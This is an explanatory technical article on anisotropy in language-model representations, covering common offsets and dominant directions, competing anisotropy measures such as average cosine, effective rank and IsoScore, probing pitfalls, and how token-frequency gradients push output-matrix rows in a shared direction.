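# Anisotropy in Language Model Representations and Its Link to Late-Training Saturation

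## Hidden states, the output layer and what anisotropy means

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. At each stage of the computation, it represents every piece of the text so far as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A hidden state can be treated as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In most language models, the arrows cluster around one shared direction or differ from each other mostly along a handful of directions. Researchers call this uneven use of the space anisotropy. In some small models, it rises abruptly late in training, at about the point where the model stops improving and gets worse, which is known as saturation. This timing interests people who train small models, but anisotropy also matters more widely because many methods for finding out what a model represents rely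 on angles, distances or variance among hidden states.

### From a token to a prediction

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. An embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary entry maps each token to its embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Part of the correction comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A token's hidden state at layer 10 is therefore its embedding plus ten corrections. Anything large that an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

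After the last layer, and usually a rescaling step, the model has a final hidden state h. It multiplies h by the unembedding matrix W, which has V rows and d columns. This gives one score per vocabulary token, the dot product of that token's row with h. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p = softmax(Wh), so that pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

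*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) starts from the same equation. For example, suppose d = 2, the vocabulary has three tokens with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and h = (2, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the text continues with the first token, the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the average loss.

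Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the rows can shift together without affecting the predictions. The predictions do change if the same vector m is added to every hidden state, because this adds the same scores Wm in every context, and those scores favor some tokens over others.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models in which d ranges from 512 to 5,120. The vocabulary size V is much larger. Godey and colleagues give about 30,000 tokens for Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, and about 50,000 for Pythia, and newer vocabularies tend to be larger still. In the smallest Pythia model, the embedding and unembedding matrices hold nearly three quarters of the 70 million parameters. Because d is smaller than V, the scores Wh can only fill a d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space,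 and this limit on what the model can express is called the softmax bottleneck.

### Angles, means and spread

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction and have cosine 1, perpendicular vectors have cosine 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have cosine −1. The mean vector of a set is the sum of its vectors divided by their number.

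The variance of a set of points along a direction measures how spread out they are in that direction. If each point is projected onto a line in that direction, the variance is the average squared distance of the projections from their mean. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. For a cigar-shaped cloud of points, it runs along the cigar's length. The second is the direction with the largest variance at a right angle to the first, and each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are d of them.

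Multiplying every point in a ball of radius one by a three-by-three matrix turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and the matrix's singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. If the three values are equal, the shape is still a ball, but if one is large and two are small, it is long and thin. Researchers compute singular values for W and for tables whose rows are hidden states. If they first subtract the mean vector from each row of such a table, the squared singular values are proportional to the variances along the principal components.

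### Two forms of anisotropy

A set of vectors is isotropic if every direction is equally likely, and anisotropic otherwise. There are two quite separate ways to fail the test, and four points on a plane are enough to show them. Take (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is zero, and the average cosine over the six pairs is −0.33. (With many evenly spread vectors it would be close to zero.)

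Adding 10 to every first coordinate raises the average cosine to 0.99 without changing the distance between any two points. The vectors now point in nearly the same direction because they share a large mean vector, called a common offset. Multiplying every first coordinate of the original four points by 10 instead leaves the mean at zero and the average cosine at −0.33, but 99% of the variance now lies along one axis, called a dominant direction.

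The split goes back to work on static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several published sets of these vectors and found both forms in each. The shared mean vector was roughly one sixth to one half the average length of a word vector. After they subtracted it, most of the remaining variation was in about 10 of 300 dimensions, and the top two of those correlated with word frequency.

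In hidden states, the two forms can occur together or separately. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models from five families on text in ten languages. At each layer, they computed the average cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states and counted the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance. The table gives some of their figures, each from one layer near the middle of the network.

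| Model | d | Average cosine similarity | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model that Meta released in 2022, and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, have the same average cosine. Their geometry is otherwise very different. A perfectly even spread over 4,096 dimensions would need about 4,014 components, so OPT-6.7B is not far from an even cloud that sits a long way from the origin. That fits an argument by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu from 2021, which Holmström and colleagues summarise: much apparent anisotropy is a common shift, and the remainder looks closer to isotropic once one subtracts the mean. It does not fit Qwen3-8B, where nearly all the variance lies in a plane or even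 on a line. (Two is the lowest count the procedure can return.)

The two forms of anisotropy need different explanations. A common offset arises when something pushes every vector the same way, and token frequency and the optimizer are possible causes. Dominant directions arise when tokens move by very different amounts along the same line, for instance because a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates.

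A common offset and dominant directions also distort measurements in different ways. A common offset inflates cosines but leaves distances unchanged, and centering (subtracting the mean vector from every hidden state) removes it. Dominant directions remain after centering. Holmström and colleagues saw the difference when they compared ways of scoring how much a model shares representations across languages. One score uses each token's nearest neighbours by cosine, and centering changed its peak value by at most 0.010 in any of the 21 models. When they computed the same score on sentence averages, centering changed it by up to 0.127, so the offset is not always harmless. Dominant directions caused a worse problem for a method that first keeps only the components covering 98% of the variance. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, that step discarded everything outside a two-dimensional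 plane.

None of this makes anisotropy a defect. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most anisotropic families in that comparison and also the best at transferring a task learned in English to other languages. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first treated anisotropy as a pathology and then began to doubt that view. One reason for doubt comes from *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024), which argues that strict isotropy rules out clusters, so a model that sorts its inputs into groups has to be somewhat anisotropic.

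Papers also use "anisotropy" to describe different sets of vectors in a model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that the embedding matrix of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times as anisotropic as that of the next most anisotropic of six large models. This result is about the input embeddings and does not establish how anisotropic the hidden states are twenty layers later.

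### The narrow cone

Most discussion of anisotropy in hidden states starts from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which compared three models: ELMo, which used an older recurrent design with two hidden layers, and the 12-layer versions of the transformers BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh fed them sentences from public sentence-similarity datasets, chosen because the same words recur there in different contexts, and kept words that appeared in at least five contexts. The paper measured each layer's anisotropy as the average cosine similarity over 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

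The average cosine similarity between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which uses no context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. It also tended to rise with depth in BERT and ELMo, though BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh interpreted this to mean that all the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and suggested that the cone is inherent to the process of building context into word vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

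The study used the figure mainly as a baseline. Suppose the vectors for "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, that would mean context hardly affects them. But if random words average 0.99, context affects them strongly, because two uses of "dog" differ more on average than two unrelated words do. After this correction, GPT-2's last layer, which has the narrowest cone, was also the most sensitive to context, so a narrow cone can still hold a great deal of information.

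A common offset produces an average cosine near 1, as the shifted four points show, whether the cloud inside the cone is round or flat. The layer profile is specific to models from 2018 and 2019. Holmström and colleagues found average cosines above 0.85 around the middle of every model they tested, although XGLM-4.5B's average dips to 0.57 over one stretch of layers. In four of their five model families, the average then drops sharply over the final two layers, where GPT-2's had peaked.

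### Saturation and the Pythia models

Godey and colleagues use the word saturation for a model that gets worse late in its training and then stays at about that worse level. Its loss falls for most of the run, turns upward and then flattens above its lowest point. In an ordinary loss plateau, each further billion tokens helps less than the last, and the loss levels off at its lowest point without rising. People also call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the maximum. Its scores no longer distinguish good models, which may well still be improving. An overfitting model keeps improving on its training text while it gets worse on new text, whereas Godey and colleagues observed the rise in loss on samples from the training corpus itself.

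Researchers can see such a turn only if they have copies of the model from many points in training. Because companies rarely publish these checkpoints, much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, then trained all eight again on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all sizes trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order. For each model they released 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten from the first 512 steps and one after every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia also keeps its embedding and unembedding matrices separate, where many models use one matrix for both, so researchers can study the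 unembedding matrix W on its own.

All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller ones saw far more tokens per parameter. The 70-million-parameter model saw about 4,300 per parameter and the largest about 25. A problem that arises only after very long training should therefore appear in the smaller models, and Godey and colleagues do report saturation in them.

Pythia has limits as evidence. From the smallest model to the largest, d grows tenfold, the number of layers grows from 6 to 36, and the peak learning rate falls by a factor of about eight, so a difference between small and large Pythia models may not be caused by d. The suite also dates from 2023, and its 300 billion training tokens are few by later standards. Holmström and colleagues put Qwen3's training data at about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as much. They also used checkpoints from SmolLM3, a 2025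 model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens.

### Probes

A readout is any method that extracts information from hidden states, and the most common one is the probe. A researcher runs text through a trained model, stores the hidden states from one layer, and trains a small separate model to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech or the language of the sentence. The original model's weights stay frozen. Like the output layer, a linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and applies a softmax, but its matrix has a row for each possible answer instead of each token.

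Probing rests on the premise, stated by Ethayarajh, that if a simple linear model can learn to predict a property accurately from hidden states, the hidden states must already encode it. High accuracy on unseen text, well above chance, supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the language model uses the information in its own predictions. The evidence is weaker with a powerful nonlinear probe, which may compute the property itself from other information in the hidden state. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The property may be absent or encoded in a form the probe cannot extract, or the probe may have had too few examples or the wrong part of the hidden state.

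Holmström and colleagues give a clear example of the last problem. They trained linear probes to tell ten languages apart, a task where guessing gives 10% accuracy. On full hidden states, the probes reached at least 96% at every layer of every model. The researchers then gave the probes only the components that cover 98% of the variance. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to about chance, while probes on the remaining 2% of the variance scored about 99%. Anyone who compressed the hidden states in the usual way before probing would have wrongly concluded that the model had discarded information about the input's language.

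## How anisotropy is measured and why the measures disagree

Researchers who call a model anisotropic may have measured its common offset, its dominant directions or some mixture of the two. Two artificial clouds of normally distributed hidden states, both with d = 1,000, help show which formula responds to which property. In cloud A, all 1,000 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and every hidden state also contains the same offset, a vector of length 100, so the cloud is round but far from the origin. Cloud B has no offset, so it is centered on the origin. One of its coordinates has variance 9,000 and the other 999 have variance 1, so a single direction holds 90% of the variance.

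### Average cosine similarity

The commonest measure takes n hidden states, scales each to length 1 to give u₁, …, uₙ, and averages the dot products over all pairs:

average cosine = Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Godey and colleagues use this formula on the hidden states of every layer, as Ethayarajh did with a sample of words. It has a simpler form. Let m be the mean of the unit vectors. Their sum is nm, and the squared length of that sum, n²|m|², consists of all the pairwise dot products plus n products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1. Subtracting n and dividing by n(n − 1) gives

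average cosine = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

With many hidden states, this is approximately |m|². Average cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when all the vectors point the same way and its minimum of −1/(n − 1) when they cancel out, which is why four evenly spread points gave −0.33. It therefore measures only the common offset of the normalized vectors. The formula also makes sampling unnecessary, since one pass through the data gives m.

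In cloud A, a typical hidden state has a squared length of about 11,000, of which the offset contributes 10,000, so the average cosine is about 0.91. Centering reduces it to about 0. In cloud B, the average cosine is about 0 even before centering, although most individual cosines are far from 0. Two hidden states that each lie one standard deviation out along the needle have a cosine of about 0.9 if they are on the same side of the origin and about −0.9 if they are on opposite sides, and these values cancel in the average.

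Centering does not always bring the average cosine to zero, because the average cosine depends on m, the mean of the normalized vectors, and centering removes the mean of the original ones. Suppose ten points lie on a line, one at 9 and nine at −1, so that their mean is 0. Normalization moves the first point to 1 and leaves the others at −1, so m is −0.8 and the average cosine between distinct points is 0.6. A few tokens with very large hidden states can produce this effect in a real model.

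### How few coordinates can decide a cosine

The cosine between two hidden states x and y is a sum over their d coordinates, with coordinate i contributing xᵢyᵢ / (|x||y|). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia, for every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. These four transformers date from 2018 and 2019 and have 768 coordinates per hidden state.

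In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was 0.89, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In the static word2vec vectors, no coordinate contributed more than 3%. The dominant transformer coordinates are outlier dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, the largest outlier dimension had a mean value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

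A coordinate can contribute a lot to the average cosine without making the cosine useless for comparing tokens. If it had the same large value for every token, it would raise all the cosines, but which pairs were more alike would still depend on the other coordinates. A coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance, as in cloud B, would add little to the average cosine but largely determine which pairs were more alike. To find out which case applied, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

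Deleting one coordinate left 3% in XLNet's last layer, 5% in BERT's layer 11, and 82% in GPT-2's last layer. Deleting three left only 23% in GPT-2's last layer. The input embeddings barely changed in three of the four models. So in the late layers, the outlier dimensions had both a large mean and a large variance, and cosine similarity effectively compared only one to five of the 768 coordinates.

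Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the models' predicted probabilities most. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

They concluded that anisotropy is an artifact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates and not a global property of the space. That goes somewhat too far, because any common offset is a single direction, whatever the coordinates. The offset in cloud A could be 100 in one coordinate or about 3.2 in each of the 1,000 coordinates, and every cosine would be the same. The experiment does establish that in these models the large directions line up with individual coordinates, and an explanation of anisotropy has to account for that.

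### The partition-function ratio

An older measure comes from a 2016 theory of word vectors by Arora and colleagues. For vectors v₁, …, vₙ and a direction c of length 1, the partition function is

Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(c·vᵢ)

The theory requires Z(c) to be about the same in every direction. Mu and Viswanath turned this requirement into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfectly isotropic set:

I = min Z(c) / max Z(c), over all c of length 1

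If the vectors are the rows of W, Z(c) is the softmax denominator for a hidden state c. A ratio near 1 means that the denominator hardly depends on the direction of c, at least when c has length 1. Real hidden states are usually much longer.

In the expansion of the exponential, the first term that depends on c contains the sum of the vectors, so a common offset lowers I. The next term contains their squared projections on c, so dominant directions lower I too. A low I does not indicate which of them is responsible. Mu and Viswanath removed both the mean and the top two or three directions from static word vectors, and I rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

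Z can't be computed for every direction, so they computed it only for the eigenvectors of VᵀV, the principal directions of the uncentered data, where V is the table of vectors. This approximation tests each direction but not its opposite, which matters when there is an offset. For example, if every vector in cloud A is scaled to a hundredth of its original length, the exact ratio is 0.14 but the approximation gives 0.37. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) found that rotation alone could move a cloud's approximate score from 0.45 to 0.67.

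A more serious weakness is that the measure depends on the vectors' length. Cloud B has a ratio of practically 0 at its original size, 0.64 at a hundredth of that size and more than 0.99 at a thousandth, although its shape stays the same. Rudman and colleagues found that the ratio fails a simple rescaling test, but the later *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as independent of magnitude.

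Kulkarni and colleagues applied the ratio to the unembedding matrices of 108 small models and found values close to 0.5 for most of them. The exceptions were models trained with little weight decay, which had lower ratios and so appeared more anisotropic. Weight decay continually shrinks a model's weights, so using less of it allows longer rows. The lower ratios could therefore reflect the length of the rows rather than their arrangement.

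Rudman and colleagues also object that the ratio is close to 1 for any data with mean zero. That is true only when the vectors are short or their variance is fairly even. In one of their own tests, which used mean-zero data, the ratio fell, as it should, when the variance along one dimension grew.

### Counting directions

Several measures start from the variances along the principal components, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The simplest is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share s of the variance:

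k(s) = the smallest k for which λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ s(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The count can be anything from 1 to d, and is about sd for an isotropic cloud. Holmström and colleagues compute it for hidden states at every layer. The procedure centers the data first, so a common offset does not affect the count. This is how OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B can match in average cosine but have widely different counts.

The drawback is that the result depends on the threshold. In cloud B the first component alone covers just over 90% of the variance, so k(0.90) is 1. Reaching 98% takes another 800 components, because each adds only 0.01%. Two researchers could therefore correctly report 1 and 801 dimensions for the same cloud. Holmström and colleagues checked for this problem by lowering their threshold to 90%, and their models still fell into two groups.

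Effective rank avoids a threshold. It takes the singular values σ₁, …, σ_d of a matrix, divides each by their total to get shares pₖ that add up to 1, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

The effective rank is a soft count of directions, ranging from 1 to d. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it equals r. It does not depend on which directions they are or on the overall scale of the matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues apply it mainly to W, but also to last-layer hidden states.

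Some calculations of effective rank use variances instead of singular values, so that pₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ. This can change the result greatly, because variances are proportional to squared singular values. In cloud B, one singular value is about 94.9 times as large as each of the other 999. Its share is under 9% when calculated from singular values, which gives an effective rank of about 737, or roughly three quarters of the dimensions. When calculated from variances, its share is 90% and the effective rank is about 2.8. A paper may call either number the effective rank.

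Centering makes a similar difference. After centering, cloud A has an effective rank of 1,000 by either formula. Without centering, the offset counts as one very large direction, and the effective rank is about 723 using singular values and 2.5 using squared singular values. A low effective rank in an uncentered table of hidden states may therefore reflect only a common offset. Effective rank also cannot exceed the number of rows, so 500 hidden states have an effective rank of at most 500, however large d is.

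Authors also rescale the effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues divide it by the largest possible rank, which would turn 737 into 0.74. Godey and colleagues report a "singular entropy" for W, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of the shares pₖ from equal shares. This equals ln(d / effective rank), or about 0.31 for the same 737. It rises as the singular values become less even, so a high singular entropy means a low effective rank, despite the name.

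### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore because they thought none of the existing measures captured isotropy. They define a distribution as isotropic if its covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates, is a multiple of the identity matrix. An isotropic distribution therefore has the same variance in every direction, and its mean can be anywhere.

The procedure rotates the data onto its principal components and lists the variances. It rescales the list to the same length as a list of d ones, measures the distance between the two lists, converts that distance into a number of dimensions in use, and maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 1. The steps reduce to a short formula:

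IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), with k = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If the variance is spread equally over k directions and the rest have none, the formula returns exactly k. For example, data spread evenly over five of nine dimensions score 0.5. Cloud A scores 1, with or without centering. For cloud B, k is about 1.23 and the score is about 0.0002. Because the formula squares the variances, the largest one has even more weight than in either version of effective rank, and the score barely reflects how the other 10% of the variance is arranged.

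Rudman and colleagues compared five measures on six properties, including invariance to the mean, overall scale and rotation. Only IsoScore had all six. But the properties follow from their definition of isotropy, and sensitivity to the mean is not a fault in a measure used to detect a common offset. The comparison supports the claim that average cosine similarity measures something other than even variance more strongly than the claim that it measures nothing useful.

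They then applied the measures to hidden states from every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, all released in 2018 and 2019. IsoScore was always below 0.18, equivalent to using fewer than about 140 of the 768 dimensions evenly. For GPT and GPT-2, the equivalent was close to one dimension. IsoScore did not fall significantly with depth, whereas earlier work using cosines had found later layers to be more anisotropic. Both results can hold if the offset grows with depth while the variance is about equally concentrated in every layer.

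The paper also found lower average cosines than earlier studies. It attributed the difference to noise, since those studies sampled as few as 1,000 pairs and it sampled 250,000. Noise can explain only small differences, however, because the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

### Clusters and intrinsic dimension

Measures based on variances don't capture how the points are arranged within the cloud. Suppose the hidden states form two round balls, each with variance 1 in every direction, centered about 95 units from the origin on opposite sides. Their combined mean is zero and their covariance matrix is the same as cloud B's, so effective rank, component counts and IsoScore are also the same. Subtracting each ball's own mean, instead of the overall mean, leaves two isotropic clouds.

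In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the hidden states of models such as BERT. They argued that isotropy exists in the space once one accounts for this structure. High cosines between random tokens would then be compatible with fairly even use of directions inside each cluster.

The clusters need independent evidence, because even a cloud without clusters, such as Cloud B, would look nearly isotropic within each segment if it were sliced into a hundred or so short segments along its length. Real clusters have gaps between them, while these segments do not. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-2's hidden states are isotropic within clusters.

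Clustered data can get a perfect IsoScore, so the claim in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy rules out clusters needs qualifying for that measure. For example, four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have equal variance in both directions and score 1. Clusters do conflict with isotropy when there are fewer clusters than dimensions, as is usual for a classifier with a handful of categories. The centers of ten clusters differ along at most nine directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions those nine get extra variance.

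Intrinsic-dimension estimators address the arrangement of points directly. They ask how many numbers it would take to specify a position on the surface where the data lie, even if the surface is curved. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbors, and in a solid about eight times as many. The maximum-likelihood estimator that Levina and Bickel published in 2004 uses this growth rate. If Tⱼ is the distance from a hidden state to its j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate from k neighbors is

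dimension = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(Tₖ / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1

Researchers usually average this over many points, and some divide by d to get a score near 1 for data that fill the space. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the whole cloud does not change it, and unequal variance has little effect. Rudman and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.0 for three flat clouds whose variance was 1, 3 and 75 times as large in one direction as in the other. Clouds A and B both have a true intrinsic dimension of 1,000, so a perfect estimator would give both the same value.

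Actual estimates of intrinsic dimension would be lower, because nobody can collect enough points to cover a thousand-dimensional region densely. In tests by Rudman and colleagues, the estimate divided by the number of dimensions, d, stayed below 1 for data that used every dimension evenly, and it fell further as d grew. A low estimate for a large model is therefore partly an effect of sample size.

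The choice of points also changes what a dimension estimate measures. Estimates from a paragraph and from a whole dataset describe different point clouds, even in the same layer of the same model. *Less is More* (2025) estimates local dimensions of hidden states across whole datasets and stages of training to track generalization and fine-tuning. In earlier work, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) took their points from one paragraph at a time and found a lower average dimension for machine-written paragraphs than for human ones.

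The formulas give these values for clouds A and B. The partition-function ratio is for clouds shrunk to a hundredth of their original size, because at full size it is practically 0 for both.

| Measure | Range | A | A after centering | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | −1/(n − 1) to 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Partition-function ratio, exact | 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 1 to d | 723 | 1,000 | 737 |
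| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1 to d | 2.5 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 1 to d | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| Components for 98% of variance | 1 to d | 980 | 980 | 801 |
| IsoScore | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Intrinsic dimension, true value | up to d | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Hidden states or the unembedding matrix

There is also no reason to expect the same formula to give similar values for the hidden states and for W. Adding the same long vector to every row of W raises the average cosine between rows to nearly 1 and lowers the effective rank, but does not change the softmax output. Anisotropy in an uncentered W may therefore have no effect on the model's predictions.

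Dominant directions can also move between the hidden states h and the output matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, the scores Wh equal (WM⁻¹)(Mh). If M stretches the hidden states along one direction, M⁻¹ shrinks W along it by the same factor, so the output layer produces the same scores from a more anisotropic set of hidden states.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared hidden states and W directly in their 108 models, which follow the design of the open OLMo family and have 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. They used hidden states only from the last layer, at the last token of each input. These hidden states had a higher effective rank than W and low average cosines, and they varied much less from model to model. Models with similar effective ranks in their hidden states had very different average cosines in W, and the researchers conclude that the two should not be treated as interchangeable.

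Within W, matrices with low effective rank mostly had high average cosine, though some had high values of both. This can happen because a shared offset raises the average cosine but adds only one large singular value. Cloud A, for example, has a cosine of 0.91 and an uncentered effective rank of 723. The paper describes the relation as monotonic in its introduction and non-monotonic in its results, so the counterexamples are safer to rely on than the overall trend.

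These differences matter for any claim that more anisotropic models perform worse. Kulkarni and colleagues found only a weak relation between their measures and performance. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong one across families including LLaMA and Qwen. Models whose hidden states are more widely dispersed have lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). The paper measures dispersion as the average cosine distance between hidden states, which is 1 minus their average cosine similarity. By the formula for |m|², this rises whenever the offset of the normalized vectors shrinks, so greater dispersion need not mean that the hidden states vary along more directions.

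## How token frequency and the optimizer push vectors in a common direction

The model computes its scores as dot products between the rows of W and the final hidden states, so training moves each set of vectors in directions determined by the other. Because token frequencies are very uneven, training pulls the rows of a few common tokens toward the hidden states and pushes the rows of tens of thousands of rare tokens in the opposite direction. The size of the resulting shared offset depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

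### The gradient on a row of W

For a context with final hidden state h and next token t, the loss is

L = −ln pₜ = −wₜ·h + ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

The term −wₜ·h contributes −h to the gradient on wₜ and nothing to the gradient on any other row. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to wᵢ is h exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h), which is pᵢh. Together they give

∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves each row against its gradient. In the three-token example, h was (2, 1), the probabilities were 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the first token occurred. Its row therefore moves toward h by 0.28h times the learning rate, and the other two rows move away from h by 0.27h and 0.01h times the learning rate.

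Over n contexts, the average gradient on row i is

gᵢ = (1/n) Σ_c (pᵢ(c) − yᵢ(c)) h_c

For a token that never occurs, every yᵢ is 0 and the gradient is a sum of hidden states with positive weights, so each step moves the row away from the contexts in the data. To see what different tokens have in common, split each hidden state into the mean m and a remainder r_c that is particular to the context. Let Pᵢ be the average probability that the model gives token i, and fᵢ the token's actual frequency. Then

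gᵢ = (Pᵢ − fᵢ)m + (1/n) Σ_c (pᵢ(c) − yᵢ(c)) r_c

The sum over r_c depends on where the token occurs and where the model predicts it, so it differs from token to token. The term in m lies along the same line for every token.

An untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1/V, or 0.00002 if V is 50,000. This is 200 times too high for a token that occurs once in ten million. Training therefore moves that token's row away from m, and the token hardly ever occurs in a context that would pull the row back. Rare tokens with unrelated meanings have almost the same gradient, so their rows move in almost the same direction. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common token is 1/i times as frequent as the first, about nine in ten of the 50,000 tokens are rarer than 1/V, and their rows initially move away from m. The row of a token that makes up 5% of the text moves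 toward m instead, about 2,500 times as fast as a rare token's row moves away.

The push along m occurs only if the mean hidden state is already nonzero, and it stops once Pᵢ equals fᵢ. The resulting offset lets the model score frequent tokens higher on average than rare ones. The output layer softmax(Wh) has no separate bias for each token, so the average score of token i is wᵢ·m. If m were 0, every token would have the same average score, however rare it was. The two tokens above differ in frequency by a factor of 500,000, so their average scores should differ by about 13 (ln 500,000).

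### From W back to the hidden states

Differentiating the same loss with respect to h gives

∂L/∂h = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)wᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ − wₜ

A gradient step therefore moves h toward the row of the token that occurred and away from the average row, weighted by the predicted probabilities. (This multiplication also squeezes V error terms into d numbers, and much of the gradient is lost on the way.)

A drift in W does not automatically carry over to the hidden states. If every row contains the same vector s, its contribution to the gradient on the hidden state h is s(Σpᵢ − Σyᵢ), which is zero because both sums equal 1.

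A drift shared only by the rare tokens can also shift the hidden states. Suppose the row of every rare token has a component of −a along the direction of m, and the rows of common tokens have none. When a common token occurs but the model assigns the rare tokens a total probability of q, the gradient step moves the hidden state h in the direction of m by aq times the learning rate, which lowers the scores of all the rare tokens. Contexts in which a rare token occurs push h the other way. On average, the hidden states' offset along m grows as long as the model overestimates how often rare tokens occur. The rows of rare tokens move away from m under the same condition, so the two movements reinforce each other until the predicted frequencies are right.

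Models with weight tying use the same matrix for the input embeddings and W, so any drift in the rows of W also enters the hidden states at the first layer. This second route does not exist in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

A drift could spread by these routes, but measurements so far give them little support. Kulkarni and colleagues found almost no correlation between the effective rank of last-layer hidden states and that of W across their models. This test is not decisive, because effective rank based on singular values changes only slightly with an offset.

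### The representation degeneration problem

The best-known account of the drift comes from Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer to translate English into German on 4.5 million sentence pairs, with tied weights, d = 512 and a vocabulary of about 37,000 word pieces. Almost all pairs of rows had a positive cosine. Projected onto two dimensions, the rows formed a narrow cone, whereas word2vec vectors and the output rows of a small digit classifier spread out around the origin. A few singular values of the translation model's matrix were much larger than the rest. (A common offset alone would account for one of them.)

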